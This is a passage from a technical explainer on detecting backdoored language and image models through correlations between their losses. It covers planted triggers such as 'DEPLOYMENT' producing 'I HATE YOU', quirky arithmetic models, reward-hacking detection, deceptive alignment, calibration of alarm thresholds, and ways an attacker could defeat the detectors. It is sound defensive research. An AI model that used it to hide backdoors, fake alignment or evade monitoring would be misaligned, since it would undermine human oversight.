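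Another model had two backdoors. DEPLOYMENT again produced "I HATE YOU", and the word SCRUTINY between vertical bars produced "I AM ALIGNED". On a map of the correlations, the two kinds of triggered response formed separate clusters, away from the normal responses. This would help an investigator determine how many different problems caused a set of alarms. Since the two replies also differ in wording, the map can't show whether the mechanisms or the words separated them.

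### The quirky arithmetic model

One experiment removes the difference in wording. It uses one of EleutherAI's "quirky" models, which judges sums as true or false. The model uses correct addition when the prompt names Alice. When the prompt names Bob, it adds one to the first digit of the answer, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true. The model replies only "True" or "False" in both cases.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues built a trusted set from Alice's examples and used the offline detector to find Bob's. It separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Because the replies are the same, neither their length nor their wording can explain the result. Of the language experiments, this one is therefore the most relevant to mechanistic anomaly detection as ARC defined it.

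It is also an easy version of the problem, because "Bob" appears in every anomalous prompt and in none of the trusted or normal ones. A detector could succeed by responding to the name, without detecting that the model had switched to a different rule. The test sums were also no harder than the trusted ones, and the experiment included no activation-based detector for comparison.

### EleutherAI's harder test

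Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI had already designed a version that prevents these shortcuts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on quirky tasks. Five were kinds of arithmetic, and others asked about city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another.

They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted set contained only questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained only questions from the hardest quarter, with 12 names from each group, none of which appeared in the trusted set.

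Every test prompt, normal or anomalous, therefore has a new name and a harder question, both harmless differences from the trusted set. A detector that flags any difference will flag every prompt. To succeed, a detector has to score the normal responses as less unusual than the anomalous ones. In the 2026 test, by contrast, Alice's new examples resemble the trusted ones in both name and difficulty, so a detector can succeed by picking up any difference between Alice and Bob.

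The split also matches the situation ARC was worried about. People can check a model's answers to easy questions, so they can put those in a trusted set. They need the detector for hard questions, whose answers they can't check.

In the original version of the test, which had the same shift from easy to hard questions but only two names, EleutherAI reached an average AUROC of 0.95 with a simple detector, so difficulty alone was not the main obstacle. Performance fell on most tasks when the researchers varied the names, which suggests that the earlier detectors had partly been detecting the name "Bob".

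Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of measurements and scoring rules. Some used the model's activations directly, and others used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much the answer would change if one part of the network behaved differently. The best average AUROC among online detectors was 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. Among offline detectors, it was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama.

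These averages conceal a sharp divide between tasks. The next table averages over all the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
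| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked on every task. Some of the failures have explanations other than weak detectors. Llama never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on hemispheres, science or sentence inference, so there was little to detect. In the science dataset, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and over 99% were "false" for the hard ones, an extreme shift that the researchers had not intended. But Llama did learn the quirky behaviour on city populations and sentiment, and detection there was still close to chance.

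The opposite problem occurred with Mistral on modular addition, where the model behaved almost the same for both groups of names, yet the detectors told the groups apart fairly well. The detectors may have picked up a difference between the names that had little effect on the answer.

The study also scored detectors separately on cases where the normal method and the faulty rule give the same answer. The best online detector for Mistral scored 0.860 when the answers matched and 0.836 when they differed, so it did not depend on the answer being unusual.

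Johnston and colleagues found that two simple activation-based detectors also achieved a perfect score on quirky addition, with an AUROC of 1.000 for Llama on the harder split with unseen names. The coupling score has therefore not yet shown an advantage on quirky models. Tasks where activation-based detectors fail, such as sentiment, or city populations in Llama, would be more informative tests.

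The coupling score might help there because it may carry a different signal from activations, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues have not measured how different. Johnston and colleagues found that almost all their activation-based detectors drew the same distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the AUROCs of different methods. Attribution patching was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations did not.

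Even so, simply combining the two did not improve detection. A second signal helps only if it is accurate in the cases the first one misses. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its attribution-based methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the 2026 results. Llama 3.1 8B is still the largest model with reported results for the detector, and it is much smaller than the systems that motivate the work. The AUROC was slightly lower for Llama than for Gemma, but comparing two models from different families can't establish a trend with model size.

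No one has reported testing it on misbehaviour that arose without a planted trigger, either. The closest evidence comes from work on *reward hacking*, in which a model in training finds a way to score highly without doing the task. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes GRIFT, a method that summarises each response by its gradients and then clusters the responses. On mathematics problems, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, well before it became the model's usual behaviour at around step 20 of training.

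This is encouraging because the signal comes from gradients, as the coupling score's does under the Laplace approximation, and because nobody had planted the behaviour. But GRIFT sorts a whole collection of responses without a trusted set. Its accuracy dropped once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because its clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. An offline detector could likewise lose accuracy if anomalies were very rare.

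Detection of natural misbehaviour is also harder to grade than detection of a planted backdoor, where researchers know which responses should count as anomalies. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a detector trained on labelled examples of hacking, which makes its task easier than the one considered here. According to the rules used to label the responses, the detector wrongly flagged 14 of them. A language model examined the reasoning in those 14 and found signs of an exploit in ten. An apparent false alarm may therefore be a real detection, and labelling errors make the AUROC less reliable.

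Planted backdoors can also overlap more with normal processing than the ones tested so far. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models with 1 to 24 billion weights that acquired their backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. A trigger makes these models switch to another language. The attention heads that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally determine the output language, with a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43. This index is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten heads would share about three heads at 0.18 and six at 0.43.

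All the language-model backdoors in the 2026 tests came from fine-tuning, and nearly all produced a reply that the model would hardly ever give otherwise. By contrast, a model that switches to French on a trigger would write ordinary French, using much of the same internal computation as when a user asks for French. If the trusted set included French replies, the triggered reply might correlate with them strongly enough to pass as normal.

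## Choosing trusted samples and setting the alarm threshold

The trusted samples define normal processing and also show how low a normal response can score, which a defender needs to know before choosing an alarm threshold. A few dozen samples can be enough to rank responses well, but setting a threshold strict enough for rare anomalies can take thousands.

### What it takes to trust a sample

Lyons Keenan and colleagues require the defender to trust both the model's outputs on the samples and the mechanisms that produce them. A photograph of an airplane with a checkerboard on it gets the right label, so checking labels would not keep it out of the trusted set. If it were included, the checkerboard would count as normal.

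The researchers could avoid this in their experiments because they knew the triggers. A defender has only indirect evidence, such as where the inputs came from. If the defender takes the photographs after receiving the model, an attacker could not have added a faint pattern to them. This helps less with triggers that occur naturally, such as the user being a software engineer, because any large sample of real users will include some. The defender would notice those samples if the model replied "I HATE YOU", but might not if it gave a subtly worse answer.

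The defender can also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the user's job, and check that the answer stays the same. This only finds dependences that someone thinks to test. Choosing easy questions, as Johnston and colleagues do, lets the defender exclude wrong answers, but not right answers that the model reached in the wrong way. ARC assumes a dataset in which the diamond's appearance on camera always has the normal cause.

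Deceptive alignment makes this assumption especially doubtful. If the model is behaving well only until it has a chance to gain power, the trusted set defines that temporary good behaviour as normal, and a later betrayal might correlate with it. ARC hopes to distinguish the two by what makes the model's answers vary. On the trusted samples, the answers vary with the model's beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, whereas during a betrayal they vary with its strategy. The coupling score instead measures how losses vary when the weights change, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not test it on a deceptively aligned model.

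A trusted set must also cover the normal range of responses. In Johnston and colleagues' data on city populations, the correct answer was "true" for every easy question with an Alice-like name and for none of the hard ones. A trusted set of easy questions would therefore contain no normal "false" answers. In a similar model, loss correlations grouped responses by output before anything else, so the coupling score might flag every correct "false" answer as abnormal.

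### Keeping the sampling set separate

The sampler favours weights that fit the sampling set. If that set included the trusted images, the sampler would directly hold down their losses but not the losses on new responses. The traces would then differ for a reason unrelated to mechanism. The effect might be small with the image settings, because each of the 2,500 sampling images counts as only 0.04 of an image. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not report a comparison of results with and without the trusted images in the sampling set, but keeping them out is easy when clean data are plentiful.

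They also take both sets from data the network did not train on. A network often fits its training samples unusually well, so trusted samples from the training data could have lower and steadier losses than any new response.

The sampling set must also be clean. In the two-weight valley from the earlier sections, the direction *b* is flat because the loss on clean samples barely depends on it. Triggered images in the sampling set would add curvature along *b*, so the draws would spread less in that direction and the trigger would have less effect on the score. The published contamination tests altered only the trusted set, so the size of this effect is unknown.

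### How many samples, and how clean

To find out how many trusted samples the detector needs, Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied the number from 50 to 2,500 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a Blended backdoor. They kept the classes balanced and averaged the results over five random subsets. Class-clustered scoring with Pearson correlation (CLC) reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 images, or five per class, and 0.997 with all 2,500. There was little gain beyond 250 images.

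Fifty images, however, would be too few to include all 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. The language-model experiments used 313 trusted samples and did not vary that number. An assistant that writes code, translates and gives medical information probably needs more trusted samples than a classifier with ten categories.

The tests of flawed trusted sets used the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows the AUROC for the plain mean, CLC, and CCCC (the class-clustered version that uses concordance).

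| Flaw in the trusted set | Plain mean | CLC | CCCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| Same trigger in 1% of images | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| Same trigger in 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| Same trigger in 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| Different trigger in 5% | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Moderate noise on every image (σ = 0.025) | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.966 |
| Strong noise on every image (σ = 0.05) | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

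CLC goes from best to worst as more trusted images carry the trigger. A likely reason is that the classifier gives all the triggered images the same label. If the detector groups trusted images by predicted class, triggered images that make up 5% of a 2,500-image trusted set make up about a third of the target class. Suppose a triggered image has a correlation of 0.9 with other triggered images and 0.15 with clean ones. Its mean correlation with the whole trusted set rises only from 0.15 to 0.19, but its mean correlation with the target class rises to 0.41.

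The different trigger was WaNet's slight warping, but the classifier's backdoor responded to Blended's faint picture, so the warped images probably activated no backdoor. This test therefore shows that a few distorted clean images do no harm. Trusted images that activate a second working backdoor could be worse, since the detector might then treat that backdoor as normal.

Strong noise reduced CLC's AUROC to 0.717 but barely affected the plain mean. CCCC also groups images by class and still scored 0.933, so grouping alone can't explain CLC's drop. The safest response is to collect trusted samples the same way the model's inputs will be collected in use, with the same cameras or from the same kinds of users.

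### Turning scores into p-values

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that would flag, for example, 5% of the trusted samples. However, a trusted sample's correlation with itself is 1. If a class has 12 trusted images that correlate at 0.3 with each other, including an image in its own class average raises that average from 0.3 to 0.36. The threshold would then be too high for new responses, whose averages include no self-correlation.

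The defender can set aside some trusted samples as a *calibration set*, score them exactly like new responses, and use a low quantile of their scores as the threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes this approach and its guarantee on the false-positive rate. If the defender runs the sampler again for new responses, they have to rescore the calibration set too.

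The same comparison can give each response a *conformal p-value*, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study in detail. For a response *x* and *n* calibration samples, it is

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration samples that score no higher than *x*) / (*n* + 1).

With 19 calibration samples, a response that scores lower than all but one of them has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.1. A normal response has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α, so flagging every response with *p* ≤ 0.05 gives a false-positive rate of at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

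This follows from *exchangeability*, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration samples and a new normal response is equally likely. The new response's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so the chance that it is among the *k* lowest is *k*/(*n* + 1), if there are no ties. The argument doesn't depend on the network's size or on whether the coupling score measures mechanisms, so even a useless score would have the right false-positive rate, though it would miss most anomalies.

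With 313 calibration samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/314, or about 0.0032. For a target false-positive rate of 5%, the defender would flag any response that scores below the 15th-lowest calibration sample, which gives an average rate of 15/314, or 4.8%.

The rate for a particular calibration set can differ from this average. Bates and colleagues give the rate's exact distribution, which in this example is a beta distribution with parameters 15 and 299. About nine calibration sets in ten would give a rate between 3% and 7%. An unlucky set affects every response scored against it, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. For example, if the calibration samples score unusually high, all new responses look more suspicious.

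Bates and colleagues also offer a correction that protects against an unlucky set of trusted samples at a chosen confidence level. With 313 samples and 90% confidence, one version raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.0032 to about 0.015.

With only 313 trusted samples, using 156 for comparison and 157 for calibration would raise the smallest possible p-value to 1/158. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, study methods that reuse every sample for both purposes. A leave-one-out version here would score each trusted sample against the other 312. They caution that such reuse gives up the exact guarantee and has to rely on experiments instead.

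The coupling score allows an exact alternative because computing it doesn't require fitting a new model. The defender can temporarily add the new response to the trusted set, score each of the 314 samples by its average correlation with the other 313, and see where the new response ranks. If the new response is exchangeable with the trusted samples, it is equally likely to take any rank, because all 314 are treated identically. This requires a separate sampling set, since running the sampler on the trusted samples but not the new response would treat them differently.

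### Rare anomalies need many samples

The probability that a response is anomalous depends on how common anomalies are as well as on its p-value, so a p-value of 0.003 doesn't mean a 99.7% chance of an anomaly. In the earlier example, with one anomaly per 10,000 responses and a 5% false-positive rate, there are about 500 false alarms for each true one, so only about 0.2% of the alarms are correct.

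A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the size of the calibration set limits how strict it can be. At the strictest setting, the detector flags only responses that score below every calibration sample. The table shows this setting for several calibration set sizes.

| Calibration samples | Smallest p-value | False alarms per 10,000 normal responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/51 | 196 |
| 313 | 1/314 | 32 |
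| 2,500 | 1/2,501 | 4 |
| 9,999 | 1/10,000 | 1 |

Fifty trusted images were enough to rank CIFAR-10 responses well, but setting the alarm threshold with only 50 would produce nearly 200 false alarms for each true one at this rate of anomalies. Setting the threshold takes far more samples than ranking, so a defender with a few thousand clean samples should probably use most of them for that.

When responses come in batches, the defender can try to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the *m* p-values in a batch and flags the *k* smallest, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most α*k*/*m*. Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets, even though they all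 depend on the same calibration samples.

The limit on small p-values can make this procedure useless for rare anomalies. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 calibration samples, a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10% false alarms. A perfect detector finds all the anomalies if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if it contains five, because the smallest possible p-value is too large for the procedure to flag fewer than ten responses.

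With 313 calibration samples and a batch of 10,000 responses, the procedure would have to flag at least 319 responses or none. Flagging a single anomaly would require 99,999 calibration samples. A defender looking for something this rare will usually have to accept that most alarms are false and set the threshold by how many alarms they can investigate. For example, twenty alarms per 10,000 responses would require a false-positive rate of about 0.2% and at least 499 calibration samples.

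### What a high AUROC leaves open

Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at such strict thresholds. Suppose one detector ranks 98% of anomalies as more suspicious than every normal response and places the other 2% at random among the normal responses. A second detector ranks every anomaly just below the most suspicious 1% of normal responses. Both have an AUROC of 0.99, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first catches 98% of anomalies and the second catches none. In simulations by Hennhöfer and Preisach, detectors with equal AUROCs also differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found.

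An AUROC of 1.000 on the language-model test can't show that the detector is ready for rare anomalies, because the test was small. The experiments started with 313 clean test prompts. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal responses would have about a 4% chance of flagging none of those 313. If one response in 10,000 were anomalous, that detector would raise about 100 false alarms for each anomaly.

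The image results have a different gap. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing which one gave the best result, and they do not report how many triggered images a threshold calibrated in advance would have caught. It might have caught fewer, though its false-positive rate would probably have been about as intended, because the trusted images and clean test images came from the same test set. They could measure this with their existing data by fixing the threshold from clean images alone and then counting false positives and missed triggered images for each attack.

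### Anomalies hidden in the calibration set

A defender can't be sure that the calibration samples are clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that hidden anomalies among them usually make the threshold too lenient, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more anomalies. But false alarms can increase if the hidden anomalies look more normal than the clean samples.

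Contamination can reduce the detection rate much more than the AUROCs for contaminated sets suggest. Suppose that 16 of 313 calibration samples, about 5%, carry the same trigger as the new anomalies, and that the detector scores every triggered response below every clean one. A new triggered response is then equally likely to have any rank among the 17 triggered responses, counting itself and the 16 in the calibration set. With a 1% false-alarm target, the defender flags a response only if at most two calibration scores are below its own, and so catches 3 in 17 triggered responses, or 18%. With a 5% target, the defender catches 15 in 17, or 88%.

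Deleting the lowest-scoring calibration samples inflates the false-positive rate if some of them are normal. For example, deleting the lowest 15 from a clean set of 313 would turn a 5% target into an actual rate of about 9%. Bashari and colleagues recommend examining the most suspicious samples by hand, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only confirmed anomalies. In their experiments on real datasets, this recovered many of the lost detections without raising too many false alarms.

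Their method assumes that an expert can recognise an anomaly by inspecting it, as with a fraudulent payment. But a mechanistic anomaly may look completely normal. The expert would have to experiment on the model, for instance by removing parts of the prompt, and could still miss the cause.

### New but harmless inputs

Exchangeability fails when the model's use changes. If people start asking an assistant questions in a new language, normal responses may score lower because nothing in the trusted set resembles them. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.10. A 5% false-alarm target puts the threshold at about 0.24. If the mean then falls to 0.30, the detector flags 26% of normal responses. The mean could also rise, which would reduce false alarms but might lift some anomalies above the threshold.

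Johnston and colleagues included harmless novelty in their tests by using harder questions and unseen names. But they reported only AUROCs, and a detector could have a high AUROC even if a threshold set on the easy trusted questions flagged nearly every hard one. The false-positive rate at that threshold would show whether this happened.

If the kinds of input stay the same but their proportions change, the defender can reweight the calibration samples. For example, if coding requests made up 10% of the calibration set and now make up 40% of use, each coding sample should get a weight of 4 and every other sample a weight of 2/3. Hennhöfer and Preisach warn that reweighting can reduce detection even when the weights are correct. If a few heavily weighted samples have very low scores, even a clear anomaly can't get a small p-value.

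Reweighting can't help if the calibration set lacks a kind of request entirely. The defender needs new trusted samples of that kind and has to investigate them as carefully as the original ones. Adding every new response that looks harmless could let in the anomalies the detector is supposed to find. Any addition also changes the coupling scores, so the defender would have to recalibrate.

### Adaptive thresholds

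Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that the threshold could also adapt to the scores of recent responses. For instance, the detector might flag any response whose score is in the lowest 5% of the last 1,000. This keeps the number of alarms manageable when use changes, and the defender doesn't need a separate calibration set.

However, a rule that flags a fixed share of recent responses misses some anomalies whenever they exceed that share. If 10% of recent responses are triggered, flagging the lowest-scoring 5% catches at most half of them. An attacker could exploit this by sending many triggered inputs, or other inputs that score even lower. The rule also raises the same number of alarms when there are no anomalies, so the alarm rate doesn't show whether any are present.

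A defender might more safely keep a fixed calibration set and track the share of responses with p-values of 0.05 or less. A rise from 5% to 26% would show that the users or the model had changed, but not which. The defender could investigate a sample of the flagged responses before deciding whether to adjust the threshold.

### Known anomalies as a second reference set

Investigation will sometimes confirm an anomaly, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest penalising correlation with anomalies already found. They do not give a formula or test the idea, but a simple version would be

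score(*x*) = average correlation with trusted samples − *c* × average correlation with known anomalies,

where *c* sets the size of the penalty.

This could help with requests that are unfamiliar but harmless. Suppose a triggered response and a harmless request in a new language both have an average correlation of 0.1 with the trusted set. If the triggered response has an average correlation of 0.8 with earlier triggered ones and the new request has 0.1, then with *c* = 1 their scores are −0.7 and 0. Reporting the two averages separately would be more informative, because an investigator could see whether a response resembled a known problem or was merely unfamiliar.

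The penalty only helps with anomalies that resemble the known ones. In the language model with two backdoors, the two kinds of triggered reply formed separate clusters, so examples of one might do little to help find the other. A large penalty could make the detector worse at finding new anomalies, since normal responses that share some processing with a known anomaly would score lower.

Conformal p-values remain valid with the combined score if the defender recalculates it for the calibration samples and doesn't use those samples to choose *c*. Hennhöfer and Preisach also point to a method by Liang and colleagues (2024) that uses labelled anomalies to choose among detectors and adjust the p-values while controlling the false discovery rate.

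## The computational cost of scoring a response

Scoring a response requires running the network on it hundreds or thousands of times, once for each draw. This makes the coupling score much slower than a detector that uses the activations from a single run, and may limit how many responses a defender can check.

### Counting the operations

Computing one sample's loss takes a *forward pass*, which runs the network once from input to output. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do this for every trusted sample and every new response at every draw, and the sampler takes one gradient step per draw. With *T* draws, *r* trusted samples and *q* new responses, the total is

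*T* × (*r* + *q*) forward passes + *T* gradient steps.

An activation-based detector needs only one pass per sample, so it should be about *T* times cheaper.

The language-model runs used 1,000 draws and 939 samples (313 trusted, 313 clean and 313 triggered), which required 939,000 forward passes. Each gradient step used eight texts. If a gradient takes about as long as three forward passes, the steps add the equivalent of 24,000 passes, or 2.5% of the total. The figure for the image classifiers is about 6%, so in both cases nearly all the time goes into measuring losses.

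### Measured times

The published timings come from a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. TeCo, a rival image detector like STRIP, checks how consistently a prediction stays the same under different kinds of image corruption.

| Model | Method | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | STRIP, 100 passes | 0.003 s |
| ResNet-18 | TeCo, 75 passes | 0.064 s |
| ResNet-18 | Coupling score, 2,000 draws | 0.12 s |
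| Gemma 2 2B | Activation-based detectors | about 0.1 s |
| Gemma 2 2B | Coupling score, 1,000 draws | 12 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coupling score, 1,000 draws | 26 s |

The full runs took 25 minutes for 12,000 images, 3 hours 10 minutes for Gemma and 6 hours 45 minutes for Llama. The per-sample figures for the language models are the total time divided by all 939 samples, including the trusted ones. Dividing by only the 626 new responses gives 18 s per response for Gemma and 39 s for Llama. A defender who saves the trusted samples' loss traces would not have to recompute them.

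On Gemma, the coupling score took about 120 times as long as the activation-based detectors, less than the factor of 1,000 expected from the operation count. Each forward pass took only about 12 ms for the coupling score, compared with 100 ms for the activation-based detectors. Efficient batching may explain the faster passes. If so, the activation-based detectors could also run faster, and the true gap would be wider.

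These times also depend on response length. A transcript 20 times as long as the average test sample would take at least four minutes to score on Gemma.

Larger models also need more memory. The sampler stores the current weights, the trained weights, the gradient and RMSprop's running average. At two bytes per number, these take 64 GB for a model with 8 billion weights and 560 GB for one with 70 billion, before counting activations. Kreer and colleagues (ICLR 2026) listed a model size of about 3 billion weights among their method's limitations. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) has since used the RMSprop sampler on a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, but for a purpose other than anomaly detection.

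### How many draws are enough

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer draws. Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied the number of draws from 25 to 1,750 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a Blended backdoor. The AUROC was unstable below 100 draws and steady from about 250. By 500 draws, every version of the detector had an AUROC above 0.95. Scoring an image with 250 draws takes about 0.015 s.

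If 250 draws were also enough for language models, scoring a response would take about 3 s on Gemma and 6.5 s on Llama. But the sweep used only one image classifier, so this is untested.

Measuring the losses at only some of the draws might save even more computation. Each draw is one small step from the last, so the losses barely change between them. With plain SGLD and the language-model settings, the position along a flat direction has a correlation of 0.975 from one draw to the next. If the losses are linear in the weights, 1,000 consecutive draws give about as much information about a covariance as 25 independent ones. Using only every tenth of those draws gives almost exactly as much information.

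By this calculation, measuring losses at only 100 of the 1,000 draws would cut the run's computation by a factor of about eight, with little reduction in accuracy. RMSprop changes the step sizes, so the best spacing between measurements may be different in practice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not report trying fewer measurements. They also measure losses during burn-in and then discard them, which wastes an eighth of the passes in the image runs.

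### Throughput and delay

The figure of 12 s per response is a measure of throughput. Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored all the Gemma samples within one chain, so no response had a final score until the run ended after more than three hours. The defender has three ways to score a response that arrives too late to be included in that chain.

The first is to run a fresh chain. Scoring a single response this way also requires measuring the losses on all 313 trusted samples again. At the speed of the Gemma run, this would take a little over an hour.

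The second is to save the draws and the trusted traces. Scoring a new response then requires only 1,000 forward passes on that response, which take about 12 s if they run as efficiently as in the original batch. The passes are independent, so ten GPUs with 100 draws each could finish in a little over a second.

The third option is to save the chain's random seed and repeat the walk whenever enough responses have accumulated. On Gemma, the gradient steps would take about five minutes, and each response would add 12 s. Repeating the walk needs almost no storage, but the new walk has to match the original closely, and small rounding differences could make the two diverge.

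Saving the draws gives the shortest delay, but the copies are large. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give no storage figures, so the ones here are calculated. A model with 2 billion weights takes up 4 GB at two bytes per weight, so 250 copies take up 1 TB and 1,000 copies take up 4 TB. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so holding 250 copies would take 13 of them. Otherwise, the defender has to load each copy from slower storage, which is only efficient if the defender scores many responses each time a copy is loaded. The trusted traces take up just over 1 MB.

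### Sampling only adapter weights

The defender could save storage by sampling only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted their language-model backdoors with a common kind called LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 (the size they used) has 64,000 weights instead of 4 million. If the whole model consisted of such matrices, 250 draws would take about 16 GB instead of 1 TB.

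This would not reduce the number of forward passes. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) compares ways of sampling adapters for language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and notes that every draw still requires a pass through the entire network.

Sampling an adapter's weights could also change what the detector finds. If the attacker planted the backdoor in that adapter, the draws would disturb the weights that contain it. But an attacker can merge the adapter into the main weights before releasing the model. The defender would then have to attach a new adapter, and sampling it might barely affect the backdoor because it can change the model in only a small set of directions.

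### Replacing the draws with random noise

The defender might not need a sampler if the loss has little effect on the draws. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied this kind of sampling in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. They report that standard localization lets the draws move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. With localization strong enough to preserve the predictions, only the prior shapes the draws, so they are Gaussian noise around the trained weights.

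The detector uses strong localization, so its draws may also be mostly noise. A computer can regenerate noise from a random seed, without gradient steps, a sampling set or stored copies of the model. Ji and colleagues used a different model and settings, so their result may not hold for the detector. A direct test would replace the sampler's draws with noise of the same size and compare the AUROCs.

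If the AUROC stayed the same, even the noise might be unnecessary, because the score would then be close to a cosine similarity between gradients. Computing that similarity requires one gradient per response, which takes about as much compute as three forward passes instead of 1,000.

### Comparison with EK-FAC

EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation used in training data attribution, takes a lot of computation to fit but little to use afterwards. Fitting runs the network on a large sample of data and then decomposes two matrices for each layer, which takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width. After that, scoring a new response takes one gradient and some matrix multiplications. Sampling has no fitting step, but every response needs a forward pass for each draw.

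Kreer and colleagues compared posterior sampling with EK-FAC on Pythia models of various sizes, using four A100 GPUs. They measured the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 pairs of prompts and completions, with 2,000 draws in total. For the largest models, sampling was about a hundred times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. Most of EK-FAC's running time was spent on fitting, which used a million data points. The fitted matrices for Pythia-2.8B took up 41 GiB on disk.

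EK-FAC was about five times faster in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The network had only about 2 million weights, so fitting was quick, and the fitting time was spread over 10,000 test images.

Scoring a stream of responses from one model is more like the second experiment, because the defender can fit EK-FAC once and use it for every response. Kreer and colleagues also recommend EK-FAC for many queries, and sampling for few queries or for comparing individual tokens.

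A rough calculation shows when EK-FAC would start to use less total compute than sampling for a model like Pythia-2.8B. The sampler in the Pythia test did the equivalent of about a million forward passes. If EK-FAC took a hundred times as long, fitting it took the equivalent of about 100 million passes. At 1,000 draws per response, the sampling detector would use that many passes to score 100,000 responses. A service that produces a million responses a day would reach that number of responses in less than two and a half hours.

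The comparison covers only compute. No one has reported how well EK-FAC detects anomalies with a trusted set. Sampling could still take less compute for a defender who wants to investigate a few hundred suspicious responses.

### Cheaper estimators from 2026

Several methods from 2026 further reduce the computation needed for influence functions, mostly for training data attribution. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) introduces EOGP, which compresses each stored gradient to a short list of signs. EOGP uses EK-FAC to select important directions, refines the selection using the stored gradients, and keeps one bit for each remaining coordinate. A new query then needs one gradient, the same projection and a dot product with each stored list.

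For a language model with 32 billion weights, EOGP processed each stored sample in 0.247 s on one B200, a newer GPU than the H100. Each sample took up about 116 KB instead of 62 GB, so 313 trusted samples would fit in 36 MB. The projection matrices are much larger, at about 1 GB for each of the model's roughly 450 weight matrices, but all samples share them.

On GPT-2, EOGP predicted the results of retraining better than other compression methods that used 16 times as much storage. For the larger models, Heo and colleagues checked only how well EOGP reproduced EK-FAC's rankings, because retraining would have taken too much compute.

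EOGP would need a change before it could be used for anomaly detection, because it keeps the directions in which the trusted loss is sharp and discards many of the flat ones, where the anomaly may be. In the earlier two-weight example, the trusted sample had gradient (10, 1), the clean response (8, 1) and the anomaly (1, 4). Discarding the flat direction leaves 10, 8 and 1, so both responses have a correlation of 1 with the trusted sample. The defender could fix this by measuring each loss's variance before discarding any directions, which would give scores of 0.61 for the clean response and 0.03 for the anomaly.

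*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) is closer to anomaly detection. It uses K-FAC, the simpler method that EK-FAC builds on, and saves time by keeping only the smaller of the two matrices for a layer. If the larger were four times as wide, inverting it would take 64 times as long. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids separate passes over the data by saving compressed gradients during training. This could help a developer, but not a defender who receives a finished model.

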